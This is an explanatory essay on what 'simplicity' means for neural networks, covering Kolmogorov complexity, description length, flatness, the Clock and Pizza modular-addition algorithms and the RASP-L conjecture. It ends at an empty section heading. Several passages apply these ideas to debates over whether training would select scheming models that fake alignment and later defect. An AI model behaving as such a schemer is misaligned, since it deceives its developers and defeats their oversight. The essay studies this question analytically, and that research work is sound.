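# What simplicity means for neural networks, and how it differs from description length

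## What it means to call a learned solution simple

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Networks often have many more parameters than examples, so many different settings of the parameters fit the examples equally well but can give different answers on new inputs. Predicting a trained network's answers on new inputs therefore requires some reason to expect one of these settings, or solutions, rather than another. A common reason given is that training favours simple solutions.

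Researchers use the claim that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions to explain why networks predict well on data they were not trained on. Some writers also apply it to the goals an AI system might acquire, including the goal of a "schemer", a model that performs well in training only as a means to gaining power later. In both uses, "simple" can refer to a short program, a small circuit, small weights, a flat or large region of parameter space, or a network that compresses well. These properties often occur together, but they can also rank the same two solutions in opposite orders, so a prediction based on simplicity is hard to judge until its author specifies which one is meant.

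### Many functions, one training set

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks that take seven bits as input and output one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function can be written as a list of 128 answers, its truth table, and there are 2^128 such functions (about 3 × 10^38). The researchers trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it got all 64 right. That still leaves 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) that agree with the training data. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than a coin toss on the other 64 inputs. Networks with ordinary starting weights did much better than that when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

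Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, which Mingard and colleagues cite, all learners do equally badly on average across all possible target functions. A bias helps only when it matches the functions people want to learn.

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes the error, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce that error, and moves every parameter a little in the helpful direction. SGD changes the parameters, but the network's predictions on new inputs depend on the function it computes with them. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*,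 Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave the name "parameter-function map" to the rule that assigns to each parameter setting θ the function f_θ that the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs.

This map lets us describe a network's bias before training. If we draw the parameters at random from the distribution that sets their starting values, the probability that the network computes a function f is the prior over functions, P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues made up to 10^10 such draws for a seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 units and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas almost none would have appeared twice if all 2^128 functions were equally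 probable. They estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude by extrapolating the curve of frequencies.

The prior describes untrained networks. A separate claim is that, among the functions that fit the training data, SGD finds each with probability roughly proportional to its prior probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement with this claim on a small network. They used two variants of SGD because plain SGD never reached zero error on the task, and they wrote that the question needed much more work.

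### Counting bits

The most familiar formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program that prints "0001" 2,500 times reproduces it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability its shortest program has to contain the sequence itself, so K is about 10,000 bits. A third has four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and by the standard formula for such sequences it compresses to roughly 7,200 bits.

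The same measure applies to functions, since a truth table is also a string of bits. Three functions of seven input bits will serve as test cases throughout:

- **Constant 0** answers 0 whatever the input. In a language like Python the body of the program is the single character `0`, or 8 bits at 8 bits per character.
- **Parity** answers 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. The expression `sum(x)%2` is enough, which makes about 64 bits.
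- **A random truth table** has 128 answers fixed by coin tosses. Its program has to hold the 128 bits, plus a short instruction that looks up the right row.

The figures are rough and depend on the language, but a counting argument shows that the random table almost certainly has no short program. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, and there are 2^128 truth tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand can have a program that short.

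No program can find the shortest program for every string, so experimenters use stand-ins for K. Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues both used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which scans the truth table from left to right and gives a higher score the more new patterns the table contains.

K also demands exact reproduction, which suits a truth table but not a noisy set of measurements. The minimum description length principle (MDL) allows for errors and charges for them. In its basic form, the two-part code, one looks for the hypothesis H that minimises

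L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to describe the data D with the hypothesis in hand. Suppose 128 answers are all 0 except for three. Written out in full they take 128 bits. "All 0", followed by the positions of the three exceptions at 7 bits each, takes fewer than 40. Grünwald's own example is a curve through scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients are expensive to write down; a straight line is cheap to write down, but leaves large errors to list. The sum is smallest for something in between.

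For hypotheses that assign probabilities to data, the second term has an agreed value, −log₂ P(D|H). The first term is harder to define because, as Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Neural networks add a complication because their parameters are real numbers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-part code for a network as a message from Alice to Bob, in which Alice sends the parameters and then the training labels, coded using the network's predictions. Alice must round the parameters before she can send them, and how coarsely she rounds changes the trade-off between the two parts.

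A message that encodes a network's parameters describes one setting of them, and two settings that compute the same function may need messages of different lengths. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function under a given code as the length of the shortest hypothesis that maps to it. The function then has a single length, even though most of the settings that compute it would need longer messages.

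### Carlsmith's three senses

Much of the argument about what networks will learn uses looser language than this. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Carlsmith found that the discussion was often vague about which kind of simplicity was meant and how SGD was supposed to select for it. He distinguished three senses of simplicity.

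Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program one would get by working out what algorithm a network's weights carry out and writing it in a language such as Python. It is closely related to K, and Carlsmith attributes it to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Carlsmith notes that people who use this notion generally assume that the network carries out something more abstract than its own arithmetic. Otherwise, the re-written program might be a copy of the network, including its weights, and one could learn little from its length about any algorithm inside.

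Parameter simplicity means using few parameters to implement the algorithm. Carlsmith admits that the notion is hazy and leaves open how to measure it, but he prefers it for much of his discussion because it doesn't require choosing a programming language, and because SGD has a limited supply of parameters. If one part of the task takes fewer parameters, the rest are free for other work that lowers the error. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling available explanation of how training could favour simplicity. The same argument supports re-writing simplicity only to the extent that the two kinds of simplicity go together.

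He uses "trivial simplicity" for the sense in which "simpler" means "more probable beforehand". For example, suppose a murder happens in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more of the suspects and needs less evidence to establish.

If "simple" means whatever training favours, then the claim that training favours simple solutions means only that training favours the solutions it favours. This is true of every possible training method. Even a method that reliably produced random truth tables and never produced the constant function would have a "simplicity bias" in this sense. Since no observation could count against the claim, it doesn't help predict which solution training will produce. Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations, is different,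 as Carlsmith stresses, because it starts from an independent notion of simplicity and asserts that things simple in that sense are more probable, which might be wrong.

It is easy to go from saying that training tends to produce a function to saying that the function has a short description, because probabilities and code lengths are interchangeable. Yang and colleagues note that any probability distribution defines a code in which an outcome of probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. A function that training produces once in 1,024 runs gets a 10-bit codeword. Anyone who already knows which functions training tends to produce can therefore construct a language in which those functions have short descriptions, and then claim that training favors short descriptions, even though this follows from how the language was constructed.

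A related mistake is to confuse the simplicity of a set with the simplicity of its members. Suppose we pick one of the 2^128 truth tables uniformly at random. The statement "the result has no program shorter than 118 bits" has a probability above 99.9 percent, which makes it extremely simple in the trivial sense. Yet each table that makes the statement true is about as complex as a seven-bit function can be. Carlsmith warns against this confusion in arguments about goals, where there may be many goals of some kind even though no particular one is simple.

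A claim that networks prefer simple solutions is not circular if one can compute the simplicity measure without knowing how probable the solution is. The experiments on seven-bit functions meet this condition, because Lempel-Ziv complexity depends only on the truth table, while a function's frequency comes from sampling networks. The two could have been unrelated, but Valle Pérez and colleagues found that every function with high probability had low complexity. Mingard and colleagues then widened the spread of the starting weights in networks with tanh units. The preference for simple functions weakened, and the networks generalised worse on simple targets. Since the preference depends on the starting weights, it cannot be true by definition.

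### The candidate measures

The same ambiguity arises in science outside machine learning. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli et al., 2025) distinguishes models that have few components from models that are inflexible, meaning they could fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by the first standard and parsimonious by the second. The paper adds that it is unclear whether parsimony belongs to a model alone or to a model relative to the data it describes. For networks, the answer depends on the measure, so it helps to settle early what each measure applies to.

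| Measure | What it applies to | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | A finite object, such as the truth table of a function | Bits |
| Minimum description length | A hypothesis together with a data set | Bits |
| Circuit size | A function, through the smallest circuit of logic gates that computes it | Number of gates |
| Weight norm | One setting of the parameters | The parameters' own scale, squared if the norm is a sum of squares |
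| Flatness | One setting of the parameters, together with the data that define the error | Rise in error for a given small movement of the parameters |
| Parameter-space volume | All the settings that give nearly the same function or error, under a stated distribution | A probability, or its negative logarithm in bits |
| Compressibility | A trained network, a compression method and a limit on the error | Bits saved, or another measure of how far the network can shrink |

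The last row uses the measure of compressibility that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They set an error tolerance, compress the network by increasing amounts, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision, and record how much they can compress it before the error exceeds the tolerance.

Four of the measures can be stated in bits, but they are less alike than the shared unit suggests. K is the length of a program. In Urdshals and colleagues' version of the two-part code, codeword length depends on volume, so a hypothesis gets a shorter codeword when a larger share of parameter space gives nearly the same predictions. The two numbers can differ for the same function, and there is no fixed rate for converting either one into a number of gates or a sum of squared weights.

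Volume is also the measure that most easily reduces to the trivial sense of simplicity. If the stated distribution is the one from which training draws its starting weights, a function's volume is its prior probability, so functions of large volume are probable before training by definition. Two other claims about volume are not true by definition. One is that functions of large volume also have short programs. The other is that SGD tends to end up in the large regions even though it moves through parameter space step by step and does not draw settings at random.

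## Decide whether the behaviour or the mechanism is being measured

A truth table doesn't show how the answers are computed. Suppose two networks both compute the parity of seven bits. One adds up the inputs and checks whether the total is odd, while the other stores all 128 answers and looks up the right one. Their truth tables are identical, so the tables have the same Kolmogorov complexity, around 64 bits by the rough Python count, although writing out the table takes 128 bits.

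The reason lies in the definition. For a function f, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines

K(f) = min { K(i) : machine Tᵢ computes f }.

K is the length of the shortest description of any machine that computes f. A particular network is only one of those machines, so K doesn't rise if the network's method is complicated. A low K is therefore no evidence that the network itself works in a simple way.

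You can't read K(f), the length of the shortest program for a function f, off a network that computes f. Any program for f gives an upper bound on K(f), but as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out, no procedure can decide in general whether a given program is the shortest. You can at least check whether a program computes a seven-bit function by testing it on all 128 inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, that test never finishes, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* concludes that you can't converge on K(f) from the function's outputs alone. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test, so a claim that its overall behaviour has a short description usually rests on a guess about the program behind it.

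Conversely, a short mechanism can produce outputs that look irregular. The Python expression `n**3%59` cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by 59. For n from 20 to 26 it gives 35, 57, 28, 13, 18, 49 and 53. The expression takes 56 bits, whereas a plain list of its 59 outputs, at six bits each, takes 354. The short expression keeps K low, but the Lempel-Ziv score would be high because the list has hardly any repeated patterns. Judging a function by a clumsy mechanism, or by the look of its outputs, makes it seem more complex than it is.

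Furuta and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned to multiply and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They saw no clear structure in what the networks had learned. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the coordinates. If we relabel each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which we must raise a fixed base to get that number, multiplication becomes addition, and the networks' method is one that researchers already knew from networks that add.

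### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small networks can learn it perfectly, and researchers can then examine how they compute the answers. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the input pairs. The transformer eventually got the other 70 percent right as well, and the researchers worked out how.

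*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether other networks would learn the same method, using a dial of 59 numbers and two versions of a one-layer transformer. A transformer's attention step normally uses the input to compute how strongly to mix information from different positions, which allows the network to multiply one quantity by another. Model B computed these weights from the input, while Model A used constant weights, which left it without an easy way to multiply.

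Both models learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. From there, Zhong and colleagues argue, they diverged:

- **The Clock** (Model B) adds the two angles. It relies on identities such as cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which need products.
- **The Pizza** (Model A) takes the midpoint between the two points. On a twelve-hour dial, 2+6, 3+5 and 9+11 all make 8, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that joins 4 and 10. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line is nearest, and absolute values are enough for that.

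The Pizza has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 sit opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, where all the lines cross, although the answers are 8 and 10. This weakness shows up in the formulas for the score that each method gives a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

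So one can tell the methods apart by checking whether the score of the correct answer depends on a−b. Zhong and colleagues rated this from 0 (it depends strongly) to 1 (it doesn't depend), and got 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in the representations of a and b. The Pizza adds the two representations first, so the responses should match. Their similarity was 99.37 percent in Model A and 33.36 percent in Model B. When they kept only one circle of Model A, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the failures occurred at particular values of a−b. The full network avoids those failures by combining several circles with different spacings.

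They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two models. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. The variety went beyond these two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs had circular representations, and the share was 6 to 12 percent among those with two to four layers. Others learned lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

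All these networks give the answer `(a+b)%59`, which is eight characters of Python, so their answers all have the same K. Their scores differ, though, so Clock and Pizza are different functions if the scores count as the output.

### Is it really a different algorithm?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the split. They grouped all the neurons that work on the same circle and looked at their combined input. In networks of the Model B type, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, they found the same flat disc of midpoints that is supposed to mark a Pizza. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair each neuron responds to most strongly. On a statistical measure of distance, the two architectures were 0.034 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from a network that receives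 the two numbers side by side. They conclude that the two architectures run the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

Their case is good for the first layer but weaker for the whole network. The small difference they found is statistically significant. When they applied Zhong and colleagues' test of matching responses to their own networks, the distance between the architectures was 0.775, compared with 1.24 to 1.35 between either one and the side-by-side network. They show that the test misclassifies some networks, but a distance of 0.775 is hard to reconcile with identical computation throughout.

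An earlier paper from much of the same team offers a reading that seems more useful to me. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one scheme. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and a handful of circles is enough to single out one answer. The paper compares this scheme to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures without changing the method.

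Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes, and so does the length of that algorithm. An outline of the shared scheme is short and covers both models, but adding the extra Pizza factor makes the description longer and limits it to one of them. The most detailed description is the full list of weights.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) ties each comparison to a chosen level of abstraction and shows that definitions of "same algorithm" go wrong without one. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate. A test that used the networks' internal representations, but no description of the algorithms, distinguished the six. The average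 similarity was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between those and the two that count, so "same algorithm" can be a matter of degree.

The Clock dispute doesn't affect a simpler kind of evidence that networks can behave alike but work differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to track parity. All 30 were 100 percent accurate. The researchers copied the activity of a few hidden units from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first input. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90 percent of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also prove that, for any chosen number of steps, every recurrent network has a non-recurrent counterpart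 that gives identical outputs after that many steps, so no number of input-output trials at that point can distinguish the two.

### Three things a claim can be about

A claim that one solution is simpler than another may concern any of three objects:

| Object | Two networks tie when | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the training data | They give the same outputs on every training input | Training error; the bits needed to correct the predictions |
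| Behaviour on all possible inputs | They compute the same function | K of the function; its probability under random parameters |
| The internal algorithm | They reach their outputs in the same way, at a stated level of detail | Carlsmith's re-writing simplicity; the number of units or parameters the algorithm uses |

Networks that perform equally well on the training data can behave very differently on other data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that criticises the case for expecting schemers, describes experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on held-out examples, where ordinarily trained networks reached 98.5 percent. The poisoned networks were also close to the good ones in parameter space.

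If a network runs a short algorithm, its function has a short program, namely that algorithm. But we can infer little about a network's algorithm from the fact that its function has a short program. The table-reading parity network, for example, computes a function that has a short program, but it does so by looking up answers in a table.

### What this means for goals

If a schemer and an aligned model (one that pursues what its developers intended) give the same outputs on every training input, neither training error nor any simplicity measure that depends only on those outputs can separate them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts how strongly training favours a motivation from the actions it would produce and whether those actions help the AI reach deployment with influence. Under this model, training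 favours motivations equally if they produce the same actions. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment.

To break the tie, a simplicity argument has to use either behaviour on other inputs or the internal algorithm, and writers on opposite sides have chosen differently. *Counting arguments* uses behaviour on all inputs, arguing that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Carlsmith examines an argument about the algorithm, which is that schemers have simpler goals because many different goals would motivate scheming, so training could pick a very simple one. He also points to a disadvantage for schemers at the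 level of the algorithm, since they have to reason about when to defect, and the machinery for that may take up parameters.

These arguments could both be sound. A short algorithm can produce an abrupt change of conduct, just as `n**3%59` produces a messy list. The disagreement is then about whether training responds to the smoothness of the function or to the length of the algorithm. (Whether a goal is a separable part of the algorithm, with a length of its own, is a further question.)

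### Finding the object of a claim

1. Settle what counts as the output. Clock and Pizza networks agree on the answer and differ in their scores.
2. Imagine two networks with identical outputs on every possible input, such as the parity network that counts and the one that reads a table. If the claim could still call one of them simpler, it concerns the inside of the network; skip to step 4.
3. Otherwise, imagine two networks that agree only on the training inputs. If the claim could rank them, it concerns behaviour on all inputs. If it couldn't, it concerns training behaviour and is no help in choosing between solutions that fit the data equally well.
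4. For a claim about the inside, change the parameters without changing the computation and see whether the measure moves. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) did this to ten transformers trained on modular addition: an estimate of flatness grew up to 100-fold while the output probabilities stayed the same. A measure like that describes the parameters, and its user owes a further argument before applying it to the algorithm.
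5. If the measure does describe the algorithm, ask for the level of detail. Clock and Pizza are one algorithm at one level and two at another.
6. Check that the evidence concerns the same object. The sampling experiments on seven-bit functions found a bias towards simple truth tables. Someone who cites them to show that a network's internal algorithm is short still needs a reason to think the network runs anything close to the shortest program.

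## Choose the language in which length is counted

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Parity takes about 64 bits in Python, but it would take more in a language without a built-in `sum`, and a single symbol in a language with parity built in. So anyone who claims that an algorithm or a goal has a short description has chosen a language, often without naming it. People often take a theorem about program length to show that this choice is harmless.

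### The invariance theorem

A universal machine is one that can imitate any other machine once it has the right instructions. Take two universal machines, U and V, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the lengths of the shortest programs that print x on each. According to the invariance theorem, there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The number c depends on the two machines but not on x. The proof takes four steps:

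1. Because U is universal, some fixed string t makes it behave like V: given t followed by any program p, U prints whatever V prints when given p. The string t is a translator.
2. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then t followed by p is a program for x on U, and its length is |t| + K_V(x).
3. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.
4. The same argument with the machines swapped gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |t′|, where t′ is the translator in the other direction. So c is the length of the longer translator.

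The theorem is useful when x is large. A translator of 10,000 bits adds little to the length of a ten-billion-bit file. The choice of machine also matters little for prediction over long sequences because, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Arguments about goals, however, compare two short descriptions and depend on the difference in their lengths.

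Suppose goal A takes 9,000 bits on U and goal B takes 9,050. We can build V by adding a switch to the front of U. If the program is the single bit 1, V prints B. If the program starts with 0, V passes the rest to U. On V, goal B takes 1 bit and goal A takes 9,001. A translator that lets U simulate V must contain the program for B and a description of the switch, say 10,000 bits in all. The theorem still holds, because neither goal's length has changed by more than 10,000 bits, but A is 50 bits shorter than B on U and 9,000 bits longer on V.

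Steps 3 and 4 also show that A stays ahead of B on V if the two translators together are shorter than the original gap. For a gap of 50 bits, they would have to fit into about six characters of Python. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith roughly estimates that choosing a schemer's goal over a non-schemer's would save at most 50 bits. Any result that ties weight norm or parameter-space volume to Kolmogorov complexity is loose in the same way, because K itself is fixed only up to the constant.

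### Any preference can be written as a language

V looks rigged, and we would like a rule that excludes it. But as with codes built from probabilities, any preference can pass for a preference for short descriptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function f on the numbers 0 to 18. Given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the remainder taken after division by 19, fits the same three points and gives f(0) = 9. Counting the members of a family doesn't explain why we should start from the straight lines, which include the first function. There are 361 of them, but there are also 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which include the second.

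Requiring the language to be universal doesn't help either. A universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some probability, usually more to those with shorter programs. AIXI is an idealised agent that holds such a prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable rule for choosing actions, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent obeys the rule and gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. Since the agent obeys, it never gathers evidence against that world. If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI predicts worse than a coin toss would.

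The rigged machine behind this prior can be close to an ordinary one in one direction. By Leike and Hutter's bound, it needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine, where ε is the expected reward below which the agent might abandon the rule. If ε is one thousandth, that is about 10 bits. The translator in the other direction is longer because it must contain the rule.

These results concern an agent that acts. An agent that only predicts would do better, because the data would correct it. But the argument about schemers resembles the acting agent's case, because no training example can correct a prior that favours a schemer over an aligned model that behaves identically in training.

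Leike and Hutter looked for a way to single out natural machines and found none that worked. In one attempt, Markus Müller let machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more probable, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Another option is to require short translators to and from a reference machine. This still leaves the reference to be chosen, since U would exclude V and V would exclude U.

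### Length relative to what one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and replace it with accessibility. They measure how inaccessible information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, given everything the observer already has. Writing out *Hamlet* takes a long string, and compressing it shortens the string, but someone with a computer and an internet connection can retrieve it with a single command. The paper calls what the observer already has an "information vantage point" and models it as a universal machine U with a second input tape, q, which can hold anything from a Python interpreter to a snapshot of the web.

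To define the predictor M^q, we run U on a program of random bits and let U read q. M^q(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2^−n, so data that a short program can produce with access to q get a high probability.

The theorem on regret compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p. A predictor's loss on the data x is the sum, over the bits of x, of log₂(1/probability it gave to the bit that came next). Regret is the difference between the two losses, and the theorem bounds it:

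loss(M^q, x) − loss(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant.

I^q(p : x) is how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when p is available as well as q. A rival p can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data. A program that stores next year's sports results would do so, but someone with only q could write it only by luck, because Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information. An older bound included the whole length of p, but the new one leaves out irrelevant parts, such as a long random seed.

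This answers part of the objection. The rigged machine V is inaccessible to anyone who doesn't already have B, because they would need about 9,000 bits to write it. In the example with three points, a program can settle on f(x) = x after the first observation, but it could pick out the cubic that early only if the other two observations were built into it. If q contains interpreters for both Python and C, there is no need to argue over which to use, because choosing one adds only the length of its address.

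The reply helps less with goals. The constant in the theorem still depends on U, though Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can choose U to keep it small. M^q also has unlimited running time, and they describe the evidence that real networks resemble it as preliminary. More importantly, the theorem concerns loss on data, and two goals that lead to the same actions in training have the same loss there. Their relative length then depends on what q contains. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q contain common computing primitives for an untrained network, and the training data or the learned weights for a pretrained one. If q already contains the concepts behind both goals, each may need only a short pointer.

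Carlsmith grants that different measures of simplicity often reach similar conclusions, which some people would take to mean that the choice of language matters little. He uses "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is objective and independent of language, and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He notes that the agreement could have many explanations, and he declines to assume the view. He is also unsure when the constant can safely be ignored. One mundane explanation for the agreement is that people designed most programming languages for similar processors and similar users. A better test would use a language built for a very different kind of computer, and such a language exists for transformers.

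### A language for transformers

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do in one pass. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. It has two kinds of step:

- An elementwise step applies a function to each position separately.
- An attention step lets each position select other positions that meet a condition, such as holding the same symbol, and averages the values it finds there. (In the version for language models, a position can select only itself and earlier ones.)

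RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires.

Addition shows how much the choice of language changes the length of a program. In Python it takes three characters, `a+b`. A language model writes its answer from left to right, starting with the leading digit. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the leading 1 appears only because the last digits, 1 and 9, produce a carry that passes through both columns to their left. Changing 381 to 380 makes the answer 999. For each digit of the answer, the model's program therefore has to find the nearest column to the right whose digits don't add up to 9 and check whether that column produces a carry. It also has to work out which input digits belong to which column. The Python program can leave out these steps because the processor does the addition.

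Zhou, Bradley and colleagues judged RASP too permissive, so *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a restricted version, RASP-L. Its numbers are 8-bit integers, and a program can compare positions or step to the next or previous one but can't do other arithmetic on positions. The original RASP can compute parity by counting the 1s with one attention step and then applying an elementwise function that returns the remainder after division by 2. RASP-L has no short program for parity, because the count can outgrow 8 bits. Parity is therefore short in Python and in RASP but not in RASP-L, although RASP and RASP-L were both designed to describe transformers.

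### Does program length in RASP-L predict anything?

Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. They tested this by measuring length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. A transformer that has learned a short program that works at every length should succeed on these inputs, while one that has learned a shortcut that fits only the training lengths should fail. They trained small transformers from scratch, usually 20 per setting, on four tasks with simple RASP-L programs and three for which they could not write one. The table shows six of the seven tasks.

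| Task | RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Short | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Copy a sequence with no repeated symbols | Short | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | One line | Trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | No simple one | Fails |
| Parity | No simple one | Chance level at 5 or more symbols beyond training |
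| Addition | No simple one | Chance level at 5 or more symbols beyond training |

On its own, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because earlier papers had already reported that transformers struggle with parity and addition. A language designed to contain what transformers learn easily was therefore likely to leave out those two tasks. Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity" describes this circularity.

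The better evidence comes from changing a task so that its RASP-L program gets shorter or longer, and checking the prediction. For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled each digit with a letter for its column and had the network write the answer from right to left, so that it could work out each carry from the digit just written. On sums with the longest possible carries, most networks trained on more than 40 digits had perfect accuracy at 50. With the same labels but the usual left-to-right order, which needs a much longer program, none generalized.

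For parity, they had the network write down the running result after each 1 in the input. All the networks trained on inputs up to length 40 were perfect at length 50. For finding the most common symbol, they did the reverse and added written working that looks natural to a person but needs a longer RASP-L program. The networks learned more slowly and generalized worse.

Another experiment tested RASP-L program length against polynomial degree, a rival measure of simplicity. The task was to answer 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. On one existing account, transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, which here would ignore the last five bits. In RASP-L, checking all 20 bits takes one line ("look for a 0 anywhere"), and leaving out the last five would make the program more complicated. When Zhou and colleagues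 put a 0 among the last five bits, the transformer was right every time. They note that the result doesn't hold for plain feedforward networks.

This counts against simplicity realism, at least for programs of this size. Sorting is more complicated than parity in most programming languages, but it is one line in RASP-L, and transformers learn it in a form that extends to longer inputs. Recurrent networks commonly generalize on parity. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) let a transformer reuse its layers for as many steps as the problem needs, which in effect adds a loop to RASP-L, and this improved length generalization on parity, copying and addition. The useful language therefore depends on the architecture, and a claim that "neural networks" prefer short programs leaves out the architecture, which affects the prediction.

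The conjecture also has limits that its proposers acknowledge. Finding the shortest RASP-L program that fits a data set is probably impractical. Several lines of RASP-L can fit into one layer, so the number of lines is only a rough guide to what a transformer needs. The conjecture concerns outputs, and its proposers don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program. Generalization also depends on the training data, since left-to-right addition did generalize once the training set included enough long carries to rule out shortcuts.

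### From RASP-L to C-RASP

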